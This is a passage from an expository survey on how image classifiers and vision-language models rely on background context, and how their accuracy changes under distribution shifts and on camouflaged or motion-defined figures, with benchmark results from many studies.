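Results in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) support this argument. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, recognized 91.95% of the animals on common backgrounds and 82.42% on rare ones. Cropping each photograph to the animal removed most of the background and changed the scores to 90.96% and 83.02%, which narrowed the gap only from 9.5 points to 7.9. The automatic crops still contained some background and were sometimes wrong, but the animals' poses and other differences between the photographs probably also contribute to the remaining gap.

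### When context is good evidence

Janouskova and colleagues object to treating every link between an object and its background as a defect. A blurry shape at the end of a leash is probably a dog, and many fungi grow only in certain habitats. When they cropped the surroundings out of photographs of fungi, the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model trained on images of living things, fell from 18.58% to 13.64%. CLIP mistook a tightly cropped car for a plug but recognized it in the full photograph. The reverse happened with an apple, which CLIP identified in the crop but called a tennis ball in the full photograph.

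The odds calculation helps distinguish sensible use of context from error. If 10% of horses and 0.5% of cows appear on beaches wherever the program will be used, the odds of 1:5 are correct. Of every six photographs of an animal that looks like this one on a beach, five show a horse, so "horse" is the best answer even though it is wrong for this particular cow. A program that ignored the beach would make more mistakes overall.

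Relying on the beach causes errors if the program is used in a place where the ratio is different. At a coastal farm that keeps as many cows as horses on the sand, the beach is no evidence of which animal is present. The correct odds are 4:1 for a cow, but the program still calculates 1:5. A test set drawn from the original photographs would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut raises the score on those photographs.

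A program can also give the background too much weight even when the place stays the same. If a cow is in plain view, its appearance might favor "cow" by 1,000:1, so the odds would still be 50:1 for "cow" after accounting for the beach. A program that still answers "horse" has either overestimated the evidence from the background or failed to use the evidence from the cow itself. The second problem explains the transformer errors in which many patches were correctly classified but the final answer was wrong.

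Correct odds may not be enough when some mistakes do more harm than others. People rarely stand in the middle of a highway, so the context makes a dark shape there less likely to be a person. But a car that misses a person there may kill them, while one that brakes for a shadow usually does less harm. The program should therefore act at a much lower probability of a person than it would take to make "person" the most likely label.

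### Training against the shortcut

The most direct remedy is to make photographs more like character tests. In background-swapping augmentation, researchers cut objects out of training images and paste them onto backgrounds chosen independently of the object. The third factor in the odds then becomes 1, so learning it doesn't help the network.

Varatharasan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Learning Effectiveness For Object Detection and Classification in Cluttered Backgrounds*, automated the process for pictures of airplanes. One program found the airplane's pixels and painted everything else green. A second replaced the green with a cluttered scene and could also rotate or resize the airplane. Using five scenes turned 2,000 photographs into 10,000 training images. The researchers report that a detector trained on such images outperformed one trained on the airplanes in COCO. The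 two training sets also contained different airplanes, so the new backgrounds may not explain all of the improvement.

Xiao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same nine classes with and without the swap. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by 17.3 points on test images with random backgrounds, and by 22.3 points on images whose backgrounds always came from a particular wrong class. The network did barely better than chance when shown only a background, so it had largely stopped using backgrounds to predict the class. But it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background would have helped.

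Group-robust training changes the network's training objective, not the images. Researchers often test it on Waterbirds, a set of images with four groups, made by placing water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. Even without training on these images, CLIP does worse on the unusual combinations. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognized 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% of those on land.

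Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all images, while group-robust training minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst:

ordinary training: minimize the average of error(*x*) over all images *x*
group-robust training: minimize the maximum of error(*g*) over all groups *g*

Suppose 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background. A network that uses only the background has an average error rate of 5%, but it is wrong about every bird in the two groups with unusual backgrounds. A network that uses the bird and has an 8% error rate in every group does worse on average but much better on its worst group. The first network scores better under ordinary training, which minimizes average error, and the second scores better under group-robust training, which minimizes error in the worst group.

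The gain can be modest in practice. Janouskova and colleagues list 89.3% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group for GroupDRO, a standard group-robust method. They give two results for ordinary training, 80.8% from earlier work and 88.5% from their own, so the gain is either 8.5 or 0.8 percentage points. The comparison is also rough because the ordinary networks used a corrected version of the images. On Spawrious, a set of generated images in which dog breeds change backgrounds between training and testing, GroupDRO scored 80.58%, while the two ordinary networks scored 77.49% and 80.90%.

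Group-robust training also needs someone to label the background of each training image, and it can only improve groups that the training set contains. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a test in which some of these groups are missing. The test trains a classifier on pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal, showing each animal on only one background, such as snow for one and grass for the other. Most of the test images reverse the pairing. Giving more weight to exceptions can't help because the training set has none.

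Another approach removes the shortcut after training. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the last layers of a CLIP model into 4,096 components and finds words that describe each one. GPT-5-mini, a language model, then rates how closely the words relate to backgrounds or locations, and the method switches off any component that scores 3 or more out of 5. The method needs no new training images, but a component that helps recognize a beach may be useful when the beach is good evidence of what the object is.

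Janouskova and colleagues try to keep that evidence. A detector first proposes boxes that may contain an object and scores how object-like each one is. A classifier then labels each box and the whole photograph. The program multiplies the confidence in each label by the box's score (for the whole photograph, it uses the highest box score) and keeps the label with the largest product. For SigLIP2, this raised accuracy on rare CounterAnimal backgrounds from 82.42% to 84.31%, and on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual settings, from 60.68% to 64.00%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose slightly, from 82.12% to 82.41%, whereas classifying only the cropped boxes had reduced it to 77.15%.

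The combination doesn't always remove the shortcut. On Spawrious, a smaller network trained on whole pictures scored 37.91%, and one trained on crops scored 94.31%. Combining the two gave 82.95%, because the whole-picture network was sometimes more confident in the breed suggested by the background than the crop network was in the dog's actual breed.

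## Does benchmark accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Changing the background lowers most models' accuracy, but a benchmark can still help people choose among models if they all lose about the same amount. Experiments since 2019 have found this pattern in many settings. A model that beats another on ImageNet usually beats it on new photographs too, though both score lower. In other settings, including some in medicine and farming, ImageNet scores have been poor predictors of accuracy.

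### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to replicate ImageNet's test set as closely as possible with new photographs. ImageNet's creators had collected photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid online workers to select the ones that showed each category. Recht and colleagues gathered Flickr photographs from a similar period, gave workers closely matching instructions and assembled 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2. They then ran published models on both test sets.

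Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each extra point of accuracy on the original test images went with 1.11 points on the new ones. This is evidence against the explanation that the drop came from researchers tuning their models to the original images for years, since the newest models should then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. However, Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

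They suspected small differences in how people had chosen the images. For each photograph, they knew the share of workers who said it showed the category. When they matched these shares to those of the original test, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. It fell by 3.2 points when they used only photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and rose by 2.1 when they used the most frequently selected photographs. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool, yet the choice of set changed scores by about as much as replacing the worst convolutional network newer than AlexNet with the best. A line still fitted the scores in each case, so the choice of images affected the level of accuracy much more than the ranking.

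### Why the scores fall on a line

Researchers usually show such results in a scatter plot with one dot per model. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on the original test, and the vertical axis shows accuracy on the shifted test. If a model is equally accurate on both, its dot lies on the diagonal.

Percentages are an awkward scale for these plots because a one-point gain means more near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts it by only 2%. The probit scale corrects for this by replacing each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

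Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each program has a skill *s* and gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). Averaging over all the images gives

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill *s*. Scores on a second test set, with its own μ and σ, are also linear in *s*, so plotting one set of scores against the other gives a straight line.

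If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model's probit score falls by the same amount. The last column of the table shows the original scores after a fall of 0.35 on the probit scale. Fisher vectors are a method from before deep networks.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet score minus 0.35 probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
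| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

A single number reproduces all five new scores to within 1.5 points. Recht and colleagues warned against taking their model as the true explanation, and it makes the strong assumption that the same images are hard for every program. A program that recognizes cows by the grass will have trouble with different photographs than one that recognizes the animal. If a comparison includes both kinds, their scores may not fall on one line.

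### Where the line holds and where it breaks

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. The table lists some of their results. R² measures how closely the dots follow a line on the probit scale, and equals 1 if all of them lie on it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

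| Original images | Shifted images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same categories, photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | With simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps | New locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Camera traps | New locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
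| CIFAR-10 | With random noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbor classifiers, which give an image the label of the most similar training images, followed the same line as deep networks. For shifts like these, the best way to choose a model for new images is to pick the one with the highest original score.

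The result for random noise depended on its structure. When Miller and colleagues used noise in which pixels varied together as they do in CIFAR-10 photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Larochelle and colleagues had found that noise with similar neighboring pixels caused more errors in digit recognition. Noise can therefore cause more errors and still make the models' scores more predictable.

The clearest failure came from models trained to detect tumors in images of breast tissue. The test images came from a hospital that had contributed no training images and stained and scanned its samples differently. Models that scored about 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Training on artificially varied images reduced this spread but did not eliminate it.

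The correlation can even be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved for a simple type of classifier that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause large errors on shifted data. They also observed cases in which models with better original scores did worse elsewhere, and reported that shortcuts can contribute to this. In the earlier example of the two bird networks, the one that used only backgrounds scored 95% and the one that used the bird scored 92%. Where only half the birds are on their usual background, the first would score 50% and the second would still score 92%.

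We cannot tell from the original score which pattern applies. Miller and colleagues suggest that if one shift produces a line, similar shifts probably will too, but establishing the first line requires testing several models on labeled images from a new setting.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

The line provides a baseline for judging methods that are supposed to make models more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define a model's effective robustness as

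effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy the line predicts from its original score

The table works this out for two invented models, using Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76% | 82% |
| Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy the line predicts | 64.2% | 70.8% |
| Effective robustness | +5.8 points | +0.2 points |

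Model B is slightly better on the new images, but only because it is better in general. Model A has something extra, and researchers would expect a large gain if they could add it to Model B.

High effective robustness is not enough to make a model useful. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. On one dataset that checks whether answers stay correct across neighboring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they did better than their original scores predicted. But because they started from lower accuracy, the versions built on ResNet-50 were still on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary network.

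Across 204 models, most methods for improving robustness gave no effective robustness on unaltered photographs. Methods that helped with artificial noise or blur usually did not help with natural changes, such as new scenes or lighting. The character tests also used artificial clutter, but behind letters rather than in photographs, so resistance to it seems unlikely to predict resistance to natural changes any better.

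Training on larger and more varied collections was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. On ImageNetV2 and similar tests, some networks trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points, while a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23 points.

### Household objects in unusual positions

The photographs in ImageNetV2 still came from people who post pictures online, and who tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a suitable room. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided these habits by paying workers to photograph objects in their own homes and telling them how to take each picture. A phone app assigned them a kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and displayed a box to show how the object should lie.

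The app chose these conditions at random, so a teapot might lie on its side in a bedroom. The room therefore revealed little about the object, much as a CAPTCHA's texture reveals nothing about the word. The set has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet categories. All the images are for testing, and the license forbids training on them.

Six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet than on ImageNet itself. Barbu and colleagues concluded that benchmark scores are a limited guide to how well a model will perform on users' own tasks. They are right about the level of accuracy, since ImageNet scores alone could not have predicted a loss of this size. But newer models did better on both tests, and Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet scores predicted ObjectNet scores with an r² of 0.95. ObjectNet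 is therefore strong evidence that a model's accuracy can drop sharply in new conditions, but also evidence that models can keep their ranking when this happens.

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) objected that the comparison mixed two tasks. The models had been trained on ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one prominent object, while an ObjectNet photograph may show a banana on a counter full of other things. He drew boxes around the target objects in all 18,574 images of the shared categories and gave the models only what was inside the boxes. Three models then scored 10 to 15 points above the published figures.

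When Borji ran both versions with his own code, cropping to the boxes raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. This comparison is fairer because only the cropping changed. Barbu and colleagues had described many of the backgrounds as "not particularly cluttered", so even moderate clutter may have lowered accuracy considerably. But as with the camera-trap photographs, some of the gain may come from the object being larger in the crop.

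Borji also tested whether training on clutter helps models handle it. He trained three copies of a network on COCO photographs of ten kinds of object and tested each copy on the type of image it had trained on. Accuracy was 66.9% with whole photographs, 78% with images cropped to a box around the object, and 80.3% with objects cut out along their outlines. Clutter therefore lowered accuracy even when the network had trained with it, although the experiment used only 700 training images and 300 test images.

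Borji estimated that even if the boxes added 30 points to the best published ObjectNet results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. Unusual angles and rotations probably account for part of it. He also found that some labels were wrong and that people could recognize some objects only after careful inspection, so not all of the remaining errors were due to weaknesses in the models.

### Tasks that did not come from the web

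ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet test the same categories as ImageNet, but many users need a model for other tasks and retrain it on their own images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, retrained 19 ImageNet models on six such tasks. The table covers only models that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The last column gives the average gain on the task, on a 0 to 100 scale, for each additional 10 points of ImageNet accuracy.

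| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

These correlations are much weaker than those in *Accuracy on the Line*, partly because the models above 70% on ImageNet differed by only about 13 points, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet scores generally went with better results. Most models also scored above 99% on the satellite task, so better models had almost no room to improve.

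The models' scores on the eye-disease task had leveled off, but better training methods could still raise them, even though better ImageNet designs did not. More varied training images alone raised the score by about 0.03 on a scale whose maximum is 1. With such changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winners of a public competition on the task reached 0.936.

The researchers suggest that the source of the images explains much of the contrast. Earlier work found strong correlations on twelve other tasks, all of which used photographs from the web, as ImageNet does. The six applied tasks used images from clinics, microscopes, satellites and field cameras. For several of them, a model's average score on the other applied tasks predicted its rank better than its ImageNet score did. But retraining can adapt a model to a new task, so these results do not contradict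 the linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found for models that were not retrained.

### What varied web data changed

CLIP, released in 2021, was the first widely noticed model to score well above the line on several natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. For a model that scores 76% on ImageNet, a 6-point loss is an effective robustness of 5.8 points. CLIP also lost less on ObjectNet and on sketches and artworks of ImageNet objects.

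CLIP differed from earlier models in the size of its training set (400 million images), the variety of those images, and its use of captions instead of category labels. To test whether the captions explained its robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both had about the same effective robustness as other ImageNet models, so learning from captions did not by itself increase effective robustness.

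They then labeled 15 million varied Flickr images by searching the captions for category names. A model trained on these labels, without any language component, performed about as well as one trained the way CLIP was. Earlier experiments had shown that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the number of images was an unlikely cause, and variety was the remaining explanation. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on a wide range of web images without anyone having to label them.

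Varied training data might help CLIP simply because some of it resembles the test images. Its 400 million web images probably include many sketches, and perhaps near-copies of test images, so a sketch test may not be a shift for CLIP. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing every training image that was more similar to a test set than ImageNet's own images were. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and still did far better on shifted images than ImageNet models with comparable scores.

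That rules out near-copies as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against a broader version of the objection, because removing the closest matches to a sketch test from a collection can still leave many other sketches. ObjectNet is a partial check, since workers took its photographs for the test rather than finding them online. CLIP's improvement there suggests that it learned something that applies to new photographs, though phone pictures of household objects are also common on the web.

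Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) called it an open question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that 14 of the 15 most accurate models on shifted images were vision-language models. The best of them scored 0.87, while the best model trained on large collections of images without text scored 0.79. The paper suggests that language contributes something beyond the size of the training set. But these models also learned from different images. The 2022 experiments held the images constant, so they are better evidence about the effect of language.

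### The picture in 2025 and 2026

Among newer models, benchmark accuracy still tends to predict accuracy under shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing changes, found that larger versions of one model lost less accuracy under shifts. Size no longer explained the difference once the analysis accounted for the larger models' higher ordinary accuracy. They were more accurate but had no additional "effective robustness," as Taori and colleagues define it.

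An average can also hide large differences between categories. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used image-editing software to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 kinds of surroundings, such as beaches and kitchens. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points, but the drop ranged from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. Flaws in the edited images may have contributed to these drops, but a user who cares about one kind of object still can't rely on the average.

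Viewpoint also remains a problem. In *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a classifier using CLIP's features fell from 89.6% accuracy on ordinary views of objects to 63.2% on "accidental" views, the least favorable angles in the test. People may also find some of these views hard.

Some recent work tries to predict accuracy from a model's internal behavior instead of its benchmark score. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* measured how widely a model's internal representation of an image varied under a given distortion. Accuracy on distorted images fell roughly linearly as this variation increased. In one case, glass-like blur cut ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. Measuring the variation doesn't require labels, but fitting the linear relationship does. The study tested only artificial changes to existing photographs.

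### Character tests without a scatter plot

Character benchmarks predict accuracy on similar characters. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that the collection's creators had never distributed. Researchers had by then used the original 10,000 test digits for 25 years. Error rates on the new digits differed slightly, but the ranking of classifiers remained broadly reliable.

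None of the studies cited here measured the correlation between models' scores on character tests and their accuracy on real scenes, such as streets. The conclusion that the tests failed to predict real-world vision therefore rests on chronology and mechanism.

Neural networks beat people at recognizing single characters in 2005 and read 99.8% of Google's hardest CAPTCHAs in 2013, yet leading networks still failed to recognize cows on beaches in 2018 and lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet in 2019. These were different programs with different training, so the dates show only that success on characters did not soon lead to success on scenes. Vicarious's 2013 software is more direct evidence, because the same program read CAPTCHAs but failed on photographed house numbers. Success did not carry over because a CAPTCHA generator holds constant much of what varies on a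 real street, and its backgrounds give no misleading clues about the answer.

The linear relationships found for photographs can't show whether accuracy on characters predicts accuracy on scenes. They come from testing each trained model on two sets of images with the same categories, and a network trained to name 31 characters can't label a pedestrian. Researchers would have to compare designs, training each one separately on characters and on scenes, much as Fang and colleagues retrained ImageNet models on applied tasks in 2023. Fang and colleagues also note that even a model with mediocre ImageNet accuracy can reach 99% on MNIST, so a task that easy can barely separate good designs from better ones.

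The history of recognition methods gives the weak claim some support. Convolutional networks did well on CAPTCHAs in 2004 and came to dominate photographic benchmarks after AlexNet's success in 2012, and greater depth improved results on both house numbers and ImageNet. But faster processors and larger training sets also helped with both character reading and photo recognition. A fair test would train a few dozen designs on a character test hard enough to reveal differences between them, then train the same designs on street scenes, with equal data and computing power for each design. The weak claim would hold if the designs that read more characters also found more pedestrians.

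## Vision-language models and hidden figures

A user can give a vision-language model (VLM) both character tests and street scenes just by changing the question. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, VLMs read plainly visible text almost perfectly and usually recognized objects in ordinary photographs. Most failed when a figure consisted of colored dots, was hidden in the texture of a larger picture, or appeared only when it moved. The newest models do better on some of these puzzles but still miss figures that people find easily.

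### From patches to an answer

A VLM usually has an encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that describes it. The encoder's layers also update each token with information from the others. The adapter converts these tokens into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question and writes an answer.

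In one plate from a color-blindness test, orange dots form a 6 among green dots. If the image is 512 pixels square and the patches are 16 pixels square, there are 1,024 patches, each covering roughly one dot. Most patches contain the edge of a dot, but none contains a recognizable piece of the 6. To read the 6, the encoder has to group the orange patches across the image and ignore the edges of the individual dots, which are much sharper than the outline of the 6.

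The 6 can disappear before this begins, if the software shrinks the image until neighboring colors blend. It can disappear in the encoder, if the tokens record "colored dots" but not which dots are orange. It can also disappear in the adapter, if a 6 and an 8 become nearly the same input to the language model. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express the losses in the encoder and adapter as a bound:

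error in the answer ≤ *L* × (encoder loss + adapter loss)

The encoder loss is the distance between the encoder's output and an ideal description of the image for the task. The adapter loss measures how much of that output cannot be reconstructed after the adapter converts it. *L* is a constant that depends on the task, and the bound assumes that a small change in the description causes only a small change in the answer.

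The bound guarantees a small error when both losses are small, but it doesn't show that a large loss must cause an error. Gao and colleagues use a simpler argument for that. If a 6 and an 8 reach the language model as identical tokens, written reasoning can't make it right about both. Experiments are needed to show how often real models merge different images this way.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, looked for such merging inside an encoder. They divided the image into 16 blocks and measured how similar the tokens were within and between blocks. Differences between blocks were clearest around layer 7 and had largely disappeared by layer 23. This may explain why some models make little use of local detail. But tokens can be similar overall and still differ in the few numbers that matter, and these models evidently use enough local detail to read ordinary text.

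### Figures in colored dots

*ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from images like Ishihara color-blindness plates. Its generator fills a silhouette with dots, polygons, crosses or stars and surrounds it with the same shapes in other colors. It produced 70,200 images from 17,100 silhouettes.

The test has nine tasks. In some, the model must name a figure. The figure may be text, a three-digit number or one of 134 animals, and it may be rotated or partly covered. In other tasks, the model must solve a sum, count or list shapes, compare or sort them by size, or find the odd one out. Ten people answered the same questions as the models. The table shows some of the results, with plain silhouettes as a control.

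| | Plain silhouettes | Naming the figure | Counting shapes | Finding the largest of four | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 89.7% | 97.4% | 100% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 19.0% | 19.2% | 53.9% | 20.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 56.8% | 6.9% | 25.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 1.7% | 52.8% | 59.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 26.3% | 6.9% |

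Claude Sonnet 4 correctly named 87% of the plain silhouettes but only 2% of the figures in the dot patterns. It therefore recognized most of the shapes but failed at figure-ground segregation. Comparing sizes was easier, perhaps because a model can do it from the amount of each color in a region, without identifying the shape. Accuracy was lowest when the generator filled the figures with crosses, which break up the outline more than dots do.

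Zhang and colleagues also trained three of the models to connect each camouflaged figure with its plain silhouette. The method is contrastive, meaning that it rewards the encoder for making matching images similar and other pairs different. Let *c* be the encoder's summary of a camouflaged image and *o* its summary of a silhouette. For each camouflaged image, training tries to increase

exp(*c* · *o* / τ) for the matching silhouette ÷ the sum of exp(*c* · *o* / τ) for all silhouettes in the batch

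The product *c* · *o* measures similarity. The researchers set τ to 0.7, which controls how sharply the score responds to differences. If the similarity is 0.9 for the right silhouette and 0.2 for each of two others, the ratio is about 0.58. If all three are equally similar, it is 0.33. The full training objective combines this term with the usual term for giving the right answer.

The contrastive training used 10,800 pairs of images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then averaged 61.0% on the nine tasks, compared with 31.7% after training on the answers alone. It sorted shapes by size correctly 92.7% of the time, better than the people in the study, but named only 47.7% of the figures. Its accuracy on plain silhouettes rose from 60.4% to 71.9% with the contrastive method, but fell to 51.6% after training on the answers alone. These tests all used images from the same generator, so they don't show whether the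 model would find figures in another kind of clutter. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks that learned one type of noise very well but failed on another.

### Hidden words and the size of the image

Gao and colleagues did test for this kind of transfer with the Turing Eye Test, a set of 490 images containing words hidden in detailed scenes, characters on curved surfaces in perspective, figures in dot plates, and fused Chinese characters. They tested 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. No model averaged more than 0.2% with a single answer, or 0.4% when one correct answer out of 32 was enough. Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped.

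They then trained different parts of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three of the tasks. The table gives its accuracy with a single answer.

| Part trained | Hidden words | Characters in perspective | Dot plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Adapter only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Whole model | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

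The adapter and language model could evidently handle these figures once the encoder had learned to represent them. This is evidence that the encoder was the main obstacle and weakens the argument that the adapter inevitably destroys such information. But the improvement did not carry over to tasks in a different visual style.

Shrinking the image, a much simpler change, also helps VLMs read hidden words. *SemVink* (2025) reports that VLMs recognized 0% to 5.36% of hidden words and objects in full-size images, even with hints or examples. When the researchers shrank the images to 32 to 128 pixels, accuracy rose to 91% to 100%. In a large image, one stroke of a hidden letter may cross dozens of patches filled with trees or buildings. An image 128 pixels square has only 64 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a stroke may fit into a few of them, and the trees become too small to recognize.

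Gao and colleagues also found that shrinking the images helped, but that enlarging them afterward hurt performance. They concluded that the models depend on coarse meaning and superficial texture instead of real shape. The models may instead recognize letters only within a certain range of sizes relative to the patches, since enlarging the image restores its original size but not the detail. Under either explanation, the same encoder that misses a hidden word at one size can recognize it at another without further training.

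Some models can crop, zoom or run image-processing code before they answer. Gao and colleagues argue that such tools don't fix the underlying problem, because the language model still receives only an encoded version of the tool's output. For hidden words, however, the right tool, such as one that shrinks the picture, could be enough. The harder part is choosing that tool, because nothing would prompt a model to shrink the picture without some sign of a hidden word.

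Most work on tools concerns the opposite operation, zooming in. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) examined 2,753 errors by Qwen and InternVL models that disappeared after the model zoomed in. A zoom removes the surroundings, spreads the same pixels over more tokens, and sometimes restores pixels lost when the software first shrank the image. The study looked for the least demanding of these changes that would correct each error. The models needed a better rendering of pixels they already had more often than they needed new pixels. For objects, enlarging the existing pixels kept correcting more errors up to 6 to 12 times their original size, while for text the benefit leveled off by four times.

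Enlarging an image therefore helps a model recognize small objects, while shrinking it helps with hidden words. To choose the right size, the model needs some information about the target before recognizing it. Early CAPTCHA-reading programs faced a similar problem because they had to both find and name the letters.

### Shapes that appear only in motion

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MVCAP-Bench, a test made up of 600 three-second clips of moving dots. The figure and background dots look alike but move differently, so the figure is hard to recover from any single frame. A third of the clips show four-character strings, a third show rotating objects, and a third show human actions as a few moving points of light. A matched set has the same figures and questions but no background dots. Every question has six possible answers, so guessing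 would be right 16.7% of the time.

Thirty people watched a sample of the clips in a web browser. Ten models answered questions about all the clips, both in a browser and from frames supplied directly at ten per second. The table shows the best score of any model on each type of clip when frames were supplied directly, which removes the difficulty of operating a web page.

| Figure | People, with background | Best model, with background | People, figure only | Best model, figure only |
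|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 100% | 21.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotating objects | 100% | 24.5% | 100% | 78.5% |
| Human actions | 98.8% | 23.0% | 100% | 33.2% |

With the background present, no model averaged more than 20.9%. The answer format and ignorance of the letters can't explain the failure on characters, because every model tested on characters without the background scored at least 94.5%. For human actions, removing the background helped only slightly, so the models also had trouble interpreting a few moving points as a person.

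Removing the background eliminates the clutter, but it also makes the characters visible in a single still frame, so the model no longer has to combine frames. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish failure to detect motion from failure to use it for segmentation. The models also received the clips at a third of their original frame rate. The scores are good evidence that these systems, as tested, couldn't recover shapes from motion, but weaker evidence about whether the networks could learn to do so.

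### The newest models on puzzles people find easy

Most of the models in these tests are no longer the strongest available. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 2,876 questions about images. They kept a question only if three people, working independently, all answered it correctly from the image and nobody could answer it from the text alone. They then removed questions that models already answered reliably. A model received credit if at least one of its three attempts was right.

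| Type of question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a line | 28.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognizing a contour | 24.6% | 54.1% | 68.9% |
| Recognizing characters | 19.6% | 66.9% | 53.9% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 22.9% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 63.9% | 65.6% |

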